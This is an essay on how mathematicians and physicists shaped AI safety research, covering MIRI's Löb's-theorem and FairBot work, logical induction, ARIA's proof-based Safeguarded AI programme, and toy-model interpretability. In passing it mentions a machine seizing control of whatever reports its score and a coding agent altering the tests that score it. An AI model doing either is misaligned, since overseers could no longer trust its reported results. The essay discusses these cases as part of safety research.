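Quick correction helped, but it required more than available data. The radio physicists' error lasted only about two years because a rival group with its own telescope had a strong incentive to look for it. The comma-free genetic code lasted five years, until biochemists could run the experiment that disproved it. Researchers had plenty of network data soon after 1999, and some challenged the universal claim early, but they used small collections of networks and could not agree on what evidence would count against it. A field that wants its newcomers' theories tested should therefore agree on the criteria in advance and pay someone other than the theories' supporters to apply them.

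Collaboration worked best when the newcomers couldn't finish the job alone. Radio physicists needed optical astronomers to identify their sources, but econophysicists could publish in physics journals without convincing economists, and many did. Working closely with the existing researchers doesn't guarantee a good result, however. Debreu spent his career among economists, who adopted his standards and then neglected the dynamics that his methods handled badly. The outcome seems to depend on whether the people who know the subject can still reject an elegant answer.

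Newcomers also help more when they expand what a field can do than when they compete for what it already has. The radio physicists opened up a part of the spectrum that astronomers had not been using, while the Soviet mathematicians entered a profession with a limited number of jobs. AI safety could resemble either case. A physicist who brings a new method and new funding adds to the field, but one who takes a place on a programme that rejects most applicants also displaces someone else, whose questions may then go unasked.

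## What questions did mathematicians set about AI agents and provable safety?

MIRI, the Berkeley nonprofit, tried to offer mathematicians a subject that almost nobody else was studying. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) lists its open problems and gives four conditions for choosing them. Researchers had to be able to make progress immediately, ordinary AI research had to be unlikely to solve the problem anyway, the answer had to help with alignment in particular, and the work had to be too risky to leave to an AI system. Soares and Fallenstein considered software verification crucial but left it out because many people were already working on it.

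### Starting with unlimited computing power

MIRI looked for problems by asking what researchers could not solve even if the task were far easier. MIRI (2015) imagined a computer the size of Jupiter with the single goal of making as much diamond as possible. Researchers know in principle how to make such a machine maximise a score. It could treat every possible computer program as a theory of its surroundings, discard the theories that contradict its observations, and choose the actions that would score best according to the remaining theories.

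But these theories predict only what the machine will observe. To make diamond, the machine would have to identify carbon atoms in its model of the world, and keep track of them if it later discovered that atoms are made of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write that program, even for a computer of unlimited size. A machine that pursued a score instead might take control of whatever reports the score.

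MIRI defended this approach with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible moves. No computer can finish that search, but the practical program that beat the world champion more than four decades later searched parts of the same tree. The Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* offers another precedent. The computer scientist Butler Lampson used toy models to study covert channels, hidden ways for programs to pass information, two decades before anyone observed one in practice.

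These precedents help MIRI's case only if a practical solution to alignment would approximate the ideal one. A commenter on *MIRI's Approach* complained of an "obsession with exact solutions" and suggested that more computing power could make the problem harder. A machine that predicts further ahead evaluates far more possible futures, so its goals have to make sense in all of them. Developers of later language models also trained them first and then tried to find out what they had learned, rather than starting with an ideal reasoner and scaling it down.

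### Why a reasoner cannot fully trust its own proofs

Much of MIRI's early mathematics concerned AI systems that rewrite themselves. If a system rewrites itself 1,000 times, and each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting its goals, the chance that the goals survive is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, therefore wanted each version to prove that the next would keep the same goals, since a valid proof from true axioms adds no risk of error.

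The next version may be more intelligent, so the current version can't predict everything its successor will do. It has to approve the successor's reasoning in general. One natural design is a successor that acts only after proving that the action is safe. If both versions use the same axioms, the current version has to trust anything those axioms can prove.

Trusting a proof system about a statement φ means accepting that if there is a proof of φ, then φ is true. Logicians write this as □φ → φ, where □φ means "there is a proof of φ". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system that can prove □φ → φ can also prove φ. The argument works for any standard system that includes basic arithmetic.

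1. Arithmetic can express sentences that refer to themselves. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "if there is a proof of S, then φ", or □S → φ.
2. Suppose there is a proof of S. The system can verify that proof, so it can also prove □S. Putting S and □S together, it can prove φ. This whole argument fits inside the system, which therefore proves □S → □φ.
3. By assumption the system also proves □φ → φ, so it proves □S → φ.
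4. That is exactly what S says, so the system has proved S. It can then prove □S as well.
5. From □S and step 3, it proves φ.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it can already prove that statement. A system that trusted all its own proofs could prove anything, including that a dangerous action is safe. MIRI calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

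Several people have looked for ways around the problem posed by Löb's theorem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, from the Alignment Research Center, considers a reasoner that weighs rough arguments instead of requiring proofs. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to such a reasoner, but nobody has built one yet. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the problem extends beyond MIRI's models, because common logics of knowledge run into the same inconsistency once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs.

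The obstacle matters most for a system that may rewrite every part of itself. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for research on agents that approve their successors, proposed keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed while everything below it becomes very powerful. That would avoid much of the mathematical difficulty, but only if developers were willing to keep that level fixed.

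### How two programs prove that they will cooperate

Löb's theorem also has a more encouraging use. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each.

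If the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma are programs that can read each other's code, a program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. This approach is fragile, because adding an irrelevant comment to one copy would make the other defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

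Let A mean "the first FairBot cooperates" and B mean "the second FairBot cooperates". Their rules are

A ↔ □B  and  B ↔ □A

Each program appears to be waiting for the other, but they do cooperate.

1. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of A and a proof of B. So □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
2. By the programs' rules, □B makes A true and □A makes B true. So (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. Together these give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
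4. This is the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" in place of φ. The system can therefore prove A ∧ B.
5. Each FairBot eventually finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates.

Before step 4, mutual defection looks just as consistent, because two programs that found no proof would both defect. The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. If each one cooperated unless it could prove that the other would defect, the same argument would show that both defect.

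Vladimir Slepnev had already proved the basic result in an unpublished draft. Barasz and colleagues extended it to programs written in different languages and designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows what each program in the left-hand column does against the others.

| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
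|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

PrudentBot scores higher than FairBot by exploiting programs that cooperate with everyone, but no program does best against all opponents. For any program, someone can write an opponent that punishes it for some feature of its behaviour.

The proof is short because the model assumes away most of what makes cooperation difficult:

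- **Reliable code.** Each program sees exactly the code that its opponent will run, so neither can deceive the other.
- **Unlimited time.** The programs can search for proofs of any length. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Andrew Critch proved a version for programs with limited resources, but the searches could still take impractically long.
- **True axioms.** FairBot is safe from exploitation only if everything that its proof system can prove is true.
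- **Certainty.** The programs use proofs instead of probabilities and never act at random.
- **Two players and one obvious bargain.** The result doesn't explain how three programs should divide a prize, or how two should choose between several good outcomes.
- **Labelled players.** Someone has already decided what counts as an agent, what its choices are and what each outcome is worth.

Barasz and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. They asked whether intelligent agents would cooperate in a single game, answered "no, not yet", and said they had shown only that such cooperation is possible. Neural networks add a further problem, because nobody can prove from a network's weights how it will behave in a negotiation. The idea has still reached other researchers. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the FairBot argument in an appendix.

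### Probabilities for unproved statements

Soares and Fallenstein described a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone could have complete plans of the machine and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because working it out would take too long. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, since it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. An AI system faces the same problem when it predicts the behaviour of another program.

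In 2016 Scott Garrabrant, Critch and three colleagues at MIRI proposed a solution, logical induction, which works like a betting market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. The traders are all the programs that run reasonably fast, each with its own rule for buying and selling. A separate process gradually proves theorems. The prices are acceptable if no trader can make an unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss.

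Suppose the market prices statements such as "the millionth digit of π is 7" at 0.2 before anyone has computed the digits. As far as anyone can tell, about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader that sold one share in each statement would receive 0.2 per share and pay out 0.1 on average, so its profit would grow without limit. The rule forbids this, so the market must eventually price such statements at about 0.1.

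Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that finds acceptable prices. It uses a growing list of traders, caps each trader's losses, and sets prices at which their combined strategy makes essentially no money. The market comes to assign high probabilities to patterns of true statements long before they are proved. It also comes to assign a high probability to the claim that its axioms produce no contradiction in any proof up to a given length, even an enormous one. This eases the Löbian obstacle but does not prove that the axioms are consistent.

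Logical induction is perhaps MIRI's closest equivalent to Shannon's chess paper, because it defined a good answer and showed that one exists. However, its guarantees apply in the long run and don't usefully limit the mistakes made before then. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and developers of current AI systems don't rely on it.

### Agents inside the world they reason about

Most theories of rational choice place the agent outside its environment, like a person playing a video game. A real AI system runs on hardware inside its environment and is too small to hold a complete model of that environment. In 2018 Abram Demski and Garrabrant grouped the resulting problems under the name embedded agency. They asked how an agent should make decisions when it is part of its environment, how it can model something larger than itself, how it can create a successor that keeps its goals, and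 how it can prevent its own parts from working against it.

Löb's theorem shows how decisions can go wrong. Suppose a program can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and first looks for a proof of what it would receive in each case. Let φ be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing".

If the program found a proof of φ, it would take the $5 and receive $5, which would make the first half of φ true. The second half would also be true, because the program would not have taken the $10, and logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. So □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem the program can prove φ. It then takes the $5, unless it finds a different proof first.

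Every step is valid, but the choice is plainly bad. The program has to work out what would happen if it took an action that, being deterministic, it won't take. Soares and Fallenstein listed a theory of such counterfactuals as an open problem. They noted a related fault in standard causal reasoning, which recommends defecting against an exact copy of oneself even though the copy is certain to make the same choice.

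Embedded agency has some relevance to current systems. A coding agent can alter the tests used to score it because the scoring process is part of its environment. The mathematicians identified an important problem, but developers can notice and discourage this behaviour without a theory of embedded agency.

### Recruiting mathematicians with open problems

MIRI used these problems to attract people who might have ignored a general argument about AI risk. Barasz and colleagues did their work at a MIRI workshop in Berkeley in April 2013. One of them, LaVictoire, had a mathematics grant from the US National Science Foundation at the time and later joined MIRI. The strategy produced recruits and theorems, but it is much harder to show that the theorems made any AI system safer.

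Mathematical training can't fully explain the agenda, because the people who set it weren't career mathematicians. Yudkowsky has no university degree, and Nate Soares, who led MIRI from 2015, had been a software engineer. They concluded that alignment was largely a mathematical problem and then looked for mathematicians. MIRI stated in 2015 that it selected researchers for their ability in mathematics and computer science, and it counted a problem as tractable if people could do productive mathematical research on it. That criterion encourages researchers to choose problems because they are easy to study mathematically rather than because they are important, whatever the researchers' personal tastes.

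Funding doesn't convincingly explain this either, since one of MIRI's main funders had strong reservations about this research when it made a grant in 2016. Access to AI systems probably mattered more. In 2014 nobody could experiment on a language model that made plans and used tools, so theory was one of the few ways to study advanced agents. Researchers at AI companies later had such models and mostly chose experiments, but they also had commercial reasons to study their own products. Comparing the two groups therefore can't isolate the effect of the researchers' training.

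MIRI changed course when its methods fell short. It began a separate line of unpublished research in 2017 and announced in late 2020 that it was moving on because progress had been too slow. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* gave priority to policy and public communication. MIRI's leaders thought technical alignment was very unlikely to succeed in time, so they wanted governments to halt the development of AI more capable than humans. The agent foundations team left later that year. These changes suggest that MIRI cared about more than elegant mathematics. One reader welcomed the new priorities but wondered whether staff recruited for technical skill could do policy work, a lasting drawback of hiring for a single method.

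### A world model, a specification and a proof

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder, has tried a different mathematical approach. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple argued that tests can't certify powerful AI systems because these systems may exploit situations that no human has experienced. Dalrymple cited a strong amateur who beat superhuman Go programs by surrounding their stones in a ring that they failed to recognise, as evidence that such systems have surprising weaknesses. Fewer than 0.4% of papers at leading AI conferences mentioned mathematical proof or related methods. Dalrymple, like Soares, had worked as a software engineer.

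ARIA's *Funded projects* defines the three main elements of its Safeguarded AI programme. A world model describes a system's surroundings mathematically. A specification states which outcomes are acceptable, for example by limiting the probability of harm. A proof certificate is an argument, which a computer can check quickly, that a controller will meet the specification in that world model. People needn't trust the AI system that finds the proof, because a small, well-understood program can check the proof.

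A thermostat is a simple example. Let x be a room's temperature in degrees above the target. Each minute, the thermostat changes x by u, and the weather changes x by w, which is between −1 and 1.

- **World model:** the next temperature is x + u + w.
- **Controller:** u = −x/2.
- **Specification:** a room that starts within 2 degrees of the target never gets more than 3 degrees away from it.
- **Proof:** the next temperature is x/2 + w. If x is between −2 and 2, then x/2 is between −1 and 1, and adding w gives a number between −2 and 2. The room therefore always stays within 2 degrees.

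This short argument covers infinitely many sequences of weather, which testing could not do. But if someone opens a window and w reaches 3, the temperature can end up 4 degrees from the target. The world model is then wrong, even though the proof is still valid. The specification also constrains only temperature, so a controller could satisfy it while running up a large electricity bill.

The main objection to the programme is that proofs move the difficulty of alignment into the specification and the model. Ammann largely accepts this in *Safeguarded AI*, writing that as proving becomes easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to check carefully. The programme funds tools for writing and auditing specifications, as well as research on combining the preferences of the people affected. Monitors could also detect when observations stop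 matching the world model.

The objection is more serious for some applications than others. Engineers can often state what secure software must never do. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Dalrymple originally had a much more ambitious vision and expected people to eventually model all the physical and social conditions on which human flourishing depends. Nobody has a specification of that kind, and writing one would require solving much of the alignment problem.

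The programme has since moved towards the easier cases. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had abandoned a plan to fund specialised machine learning because general AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann reports that £18 million went into mathematical tools instead, and that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely.

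ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme with eight new cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA cancelled the planned second phase of work on physical systems such as energy grids, although existing projects will finish. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and the programme will end in late 2027. Cybersecurity may be a convenient place to apply proofs, but it is also an urgent one because AI has made sophisticated attacks available to more people.

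Mathematical taste may be easier to see in the programme's theory projects. At least six have titles that refer to categories or category theory, the abstract study of how mathematical structures fit together. Ammann argues that category theory can combine many kinds of model in one language, which is a practical reason to use it. A fair test would compare these projects with others that model the same systems using more conventional mathematics.

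### Is alignment a mathematical problem?

In July 2026, alignment researchers and mathematicians discussed MIRI's old problems in a forum thread. One participant recalled MIRI's message from about 2012 to 2014 that alignment might look like a programming problem but was more of a mathematical one. A former MIRI researcher replied that it was more philosophical than mathematical, because researchers still lack the basic concepts for describing minds. The former researcher doubted that anyone could point newcomers to the parts that matter, and thought that even three times as much alignment research as had been done in the past two decades would not come close to a solution.

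Another participant thought many of the problems were either badly defined or too hard. Programs are so varied that mathematicians can prove little about them in general, yet agent foundations has relied on proofs about programs from the start. Counterfactuals about logic are difficult because they describe what would follow if a logical truth were false, so philosophers first have to decide what properties a sensible answer should have. The participant still thought progress was possible if someone could make the problems tractable while keeping their connection to AI.

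Defenders of mathematical work pointed to ARIA's programme and to Vanessa Kosoy's theory of learning agents, which ARIA had also funded. One mathematician had just opened a public collection of AI-generated problems, with more than 100 pages covering eight areas. Another participant argued that mathematicians could help limit how far a self-improving system's goals drift from one version to the next. This problem is close to the one that led MIRI to Löb's theorem, and it may become more pressing as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors.

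AI systems can now prove theorems that would once have made a mathematician's career. This weakens the complaint that MIRI's problems are too hard, at least for those that someone can state precisely, but it does less to answer the complaint that the problems are badly defined. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring self-modifying systems to attach a proof to every change, partly because language models and verification tools have improved so much. Such a proof could show that a new version still satisfies a stated property. Engineers often know which property to require for software security, but nobody has yet written down one that captures what people want from a very capable AI system.

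## What have toy models of neural networks explained?

Interpretability researchers have real networks to experiment on, unlike MIRI in its early years, yet two of their most influential studies looked at tiny ones. One network only stored a list of numbers and recovered it, and the other only added. Both studies explained a great deal about these toy networks. Researchers still disagree about how much of this applies to large language models, and about whether such explanations make AI safer.

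### Three features in two dimensions

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the model harder to interpret. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether superposition could be the reason. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". The dimensions of a layer are the numbers it has available, one for each unit.

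Their toy network squeezes a list of feature values x into a shorter list h, and then tries to recover x:

h = Wx  and  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with one column for each feature, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′. Elhage and colleagues generated the data themselves, so they could control how often each feature was active (nonzero).

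Suppose there are three features but only two dimensions. If the features are equally important and rarely active, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. The columns of W are then three arrows, w₁, w₂ and w₃, each of length 1 and at 120 degrees to the others. The network estimates a feature by measuring how far the stored point lies along that feature's arrow. Each arrow extends 1 along itself and cos 120° = −1/2 along each of the others. With b set to zero, the results are as follows.

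| Active features | Stored point | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | w₁ | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | w₁ + w₂ | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, ReLU removes the interference and the network recovers the feature exactly. When two equally strong features are active, it recovers each at half strength. When all three are active at equal strength, the arrows cancel, and the result is the same as when none are active. Two features of unequal strength x₁ and x₂ come out as x₁ − x₂/2 and x₂ − x₁/2, so the weaker one disappears if it is less than half as strong as the other.

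The triangle is therefore worthwhile only if features rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and is active with probability p, independently of the others. The expected squared error is

3p²(1 − p) × 1/2 + p³ × 3 = 3p²(1 + p)/2

When the network arranges three features as a triangle in two dimensions, it makes errors only if two or three of them are active at once. It could instead give two features a dimension each and always guess the third's average value, p, which would produce an error of p(1 − p). The triangle does better whenever p is below 1/3, and at p = 0.01 its error is about 65 times smaller. Without ReLU, the features would interfere even when only one was active, and storing extra features would never be worthwhile.

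In a toy model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied by comparing its length to its overlaps with other features. In a triangle the fraction is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and the measured values clustered at 2/3 and a few other simple fractions. The researchers compared these patterns to phases of matter, energy levels and the Thomson problem of how electrons spread out on a sphere. They also thought the geometry seemed almost "too elegant to be true" and might be partly specific to the toy model. They expected superposition to occur in real networks but were much less sure that the shapes would.

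"Toy Models of Superposition" gives a safety reason for studying superposition. If researchers could list every feature in a network, they might be able to show that the features involved in deception play no part in certain computations. Superposition prevents them from making that list by going through the units one at a time.

### Why they built a toy

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes phases and energy levels, which suggests a physicist's influence, but its contribution statement points to a more mixed origin. Olah, who has no degree, suggested the toy model, and Nelson Elhage, a software engineer, ran the first experiments. Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, split the loss into terms by the number of active features, which shows why superposition suits rare features. He and Martin Wattenberg, who has a doctorate in mathematics, independently noticed that two features in one dimension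 was the simplest case worth solving.

Training in physics and mathematics shows in how the group analysed the toy model, but much less in the decision to build one. The group had a strong practical reason to build it. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers can't check whether a method has found them. They could check in the toy model because they had put the features there themselves. Lack of access to large models doesn't explain the decision, since most of the team worked at Anthropic, which was building its own.

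The models' simplicity also made the results easy to check. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the main experiments, and DeepMind's Tom McGrath found an exact solution for the case of two features in one dimension. He also found an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues had missed, in which the network stores both features in the same direction and confuses them.

### Adding on a clock face

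Modular addition works like a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 126 − 113 = 13, an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do these sums. It had a little over 200,000 weights, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

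The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers had reported this delayed learning, known as grokking, in 2022.

Nanda examined the weights and concluded that the network turns addition into rotation.

1. It places a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
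2. It combines them to find the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos w(a + b − c). This equals 1 for the correct answer, because complete turns around the circle make no difference.
4. It repeats this for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, adds up the results, and chooses the answer with the highest total.

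With a single value of k, some wrong answers could score almost as high as the correct one. For 55 + 71, the wave with k = 14 gives the correct answer, 13, a score of 1. But it gives 21 a score of 0.998, because 21 is 8 steps away and 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. The wave with k = 35 gives 21 a score of −0.99. If all five waves have equal weight, their scores add up to 5 for 13 and about 1.4 for 21.

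Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five waves greatly increased the loss, but removing everything except those waves reduced it by 70%. The formula in step 3 accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs.

The same analysis explained grokking. The network first memorised the training sums, then gradually built the rotation mechanism, and finally lost the memorised answers because training penalised large weights. Accuracy jumped only in this last phase, although the mechanism had been forming for thousands of passes. This finding was relevant to safety because dangerous behaviour that seems to appear suddenly might also have earlier signs inside the network. But Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and they had to know the finished mechanism before they could measure its growth.

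Nanda's mathematics degree probably helped him recognise the trigonometry, but the choice of task, modular addition, came from earlier machine learning experiments on grokking. Modular addition also has a known answer for every input and few enough inputs to test them all. Among his co-authors, Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt worked on machine learning at Berkeley, and Tom Lieberum, then an independent researcher, was the first to notice the repeating patterns inside the network.

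Mathematical taste better explains some of what followed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) described the trigonometric method as elegant but specific to modular addition, and extended the work to other groups, which are sets whose elements combine according to certain rules, such as the permutations (reorderings) of a list. A mathematician would naturally generalise in this direction, while someone mainly interested in chatbots might have moved to ordinary arithmetic or language. But the extension also tested whether different networks learn similar mechanisms, which is important if researchers want to reuse their explanations.

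### A long dispute about a simple sum

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that similar networks can learn different algorithms for the same sum. They called Nanda's algorithm the Clock and a new one the Pizza. A Pizza network takes the midpoint between two points on the circle and works out which slice of the disc contains it. If the points are at angles α and β, the midpoint's distance from the centre is

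|cos((α − β)/2)|

The distance from the midpoint to the centre shrinks to zero when the two points are opposite each other. On an ordinary clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are different. A Pizza network should therefore be less certain about numbers far apart on the circle, and it needs several circles to compensate.

Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network whose attention they had fixed in advance. Attention is the step that sets how much a transformer uses each input. When they isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. The team, which included the cosmologist Tegmark and the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, described the switch between algorithms as a phase transition, another term from physics.

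*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argued that both algorithms are versions of one approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In the networks, each frequency similarly picks out a set of plausible answers, and the correct answer is the one the sets have in common.

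Later that year, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined networks that Zhong's team had published, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, the values entering the layer after attention lay on almost the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. They concluded that the Clock was possible in theory but didn't arise naturally. If they are right, Nanda's findings about circles and frequencies still hold, but his account of how the network combines the two numbers needs revision.

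The extension to other groups had a similar history. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second team found the first explanation incomplete and proposed another, and that a third team then found both incomplete. These researchers could inspect every weight and try every input. Evidently an explanation can predict a network's outputs and pass tests meant to refute it, and still be partly wrong. This is worrying for anyone who wants to certify that a large model contains no deceptive mechanism. But errors are easier to find in a toy model, because a rival team can download the same network and repeat the analysis.

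Some lessons from the toy model seem to transfer to language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that three language models with several billion weights each represent numbers along a helix, which combines circles with a straight line. They proposed that the models add by a version of the Clock. Given the dispute over the small networks, the claim about circles is safer than the claim about the algorithm.

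### Looking for features in large models

Superposition suggested a method for studying large models. If a layer stores many features in a smaller number of dimensions, researchers can train a second network to spread them out again. The usual choice is a sparse autoencoder, which turns the layer's numbers h into a much longer list z and then reconstructs h from it:

z = ReLU(Eh + c)  and  h′ = Dz

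Training adjusts E, c and D to reduce |h − h′|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …). The second term keeps most entries of z at zero, so only a few features describe each input. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each entry and try to identify what those texts have in common.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried this with an autoencoder soon after the superposition paper appeared. On artificial data, it recovered almost exactly the features they had put in, but their first results on a small language model were inconclusive. A year later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). In 2024 Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers increased its strength, the model kept bringing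 up the bridge. Work on a toy model had led to a method for finding features in a large network that researchers could interpret and use to change its behavior.

The problems became clearer as more people used the tool. Barez and colleagues describe several:

- **Unused features.** In a badly tuned autoencoder, 10–50% of the entries may almost never activate.
- **Gaps.** A feature for words starting with S may fail to respond to "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has taken its place.
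- **Splitting.** A larger autoencoder may divide one feature into several, so the number of features depends partly on the size the researcher chose.
- **Instability.** Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features.

The original toy model helps explain some of these failures. In its simplest version, features are independent, and the method works best when the features' directions are nearly perpendicular. Real concepts overlap, and some are special cases of others. Elhage and colleagues had expected correlated features to matter and ran some experiments on them, but had no general theory of them.

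In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than sparse autoencoders did. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations using labelled examples. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result counts against using sparse autoencoders to find something researchers can already label, but it is weaker evidence against using them to discover things nobody thought to look for.

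In late 2026 sparse autoencoders were still a standard tool, but their reliability was in doubt. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reported a large improvement in stability but called it "far from perfect". In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) noted that general conclusions are hard to draw because researchers design and evaluate autoencoders so differently. Barez and colleagues add that autoencoders that reconstruct a layer more accurately don't reliably perform better on practical tasks.

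### Physics or biology?

Anthropic switched to a biological metaphor in 2025. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features representing Texas became active and led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

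Addition in the large model was messier than in the toy model. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. Finding the last digit is addition modulo 10, so the large model did use modular arithmetic, but as only half of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues judged that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also relies on a simplified replacement for parts of the model, and Barez and colleagues warn that such a replacement can produce the same outputs through a different mechanism.

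Researchers who think of networks as physical systems may hope for a few laws that hold across many of them, as in the phase diagrams of the superposition paper or in singular learning theory. Those who think of networks as organisms will expect training, like evolution, to produce intricate mechanisms that have to be catalogued one by one. Kästner and Crook defend the biological approach in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that studying isolated parts doesn't show how a whole system works, and that researchers should borrow the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to learn how organisms function.

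Researchers' academic training only loosely predicts their choice of metaphor. Lindsey studied neuroscience, but Joshua Batson, a senior member of the same team, has a doctorate in mathematics and had worked at a biology institute. The superposition paper, which physicists helped write, also borrowed recurring "motifs" from systems biology. The object of study may matter more, since a physicist's approach suits three features in a plane better than it suits a commercial language model. Phage research likewise started from a simple system and led to many detailed mechanisms.

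### The case against clean mechanisms

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that years of work on mechanisms had failed to provide insight into how AI behaves because the work rested on a mistaken assumption. They regard large networks as complex systems, like the weather or the brain, that nobody should expect to reduce to a short list of parts and interactions. They prefer to work top-down, first finding patterns across many units that correspond to something like honesty, then looking for finer detail if necessary. Hendrycks helped develop that alternative, so he has a stake in the argument.

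Some evidence supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection. In 2023 Lieberum, by then at DeepMind, and his colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, chooses a letter in multiple-choice tests. Their explanation worked well for the usual letters but only partly when they replaced A, B, C and D with random ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders. Their claim of total failure goes too far, because researchers have found mechanisms in real models and changed the models' behaviour by altering those mechanisms, but their objection is stronger against the hope of explaining a model completely.

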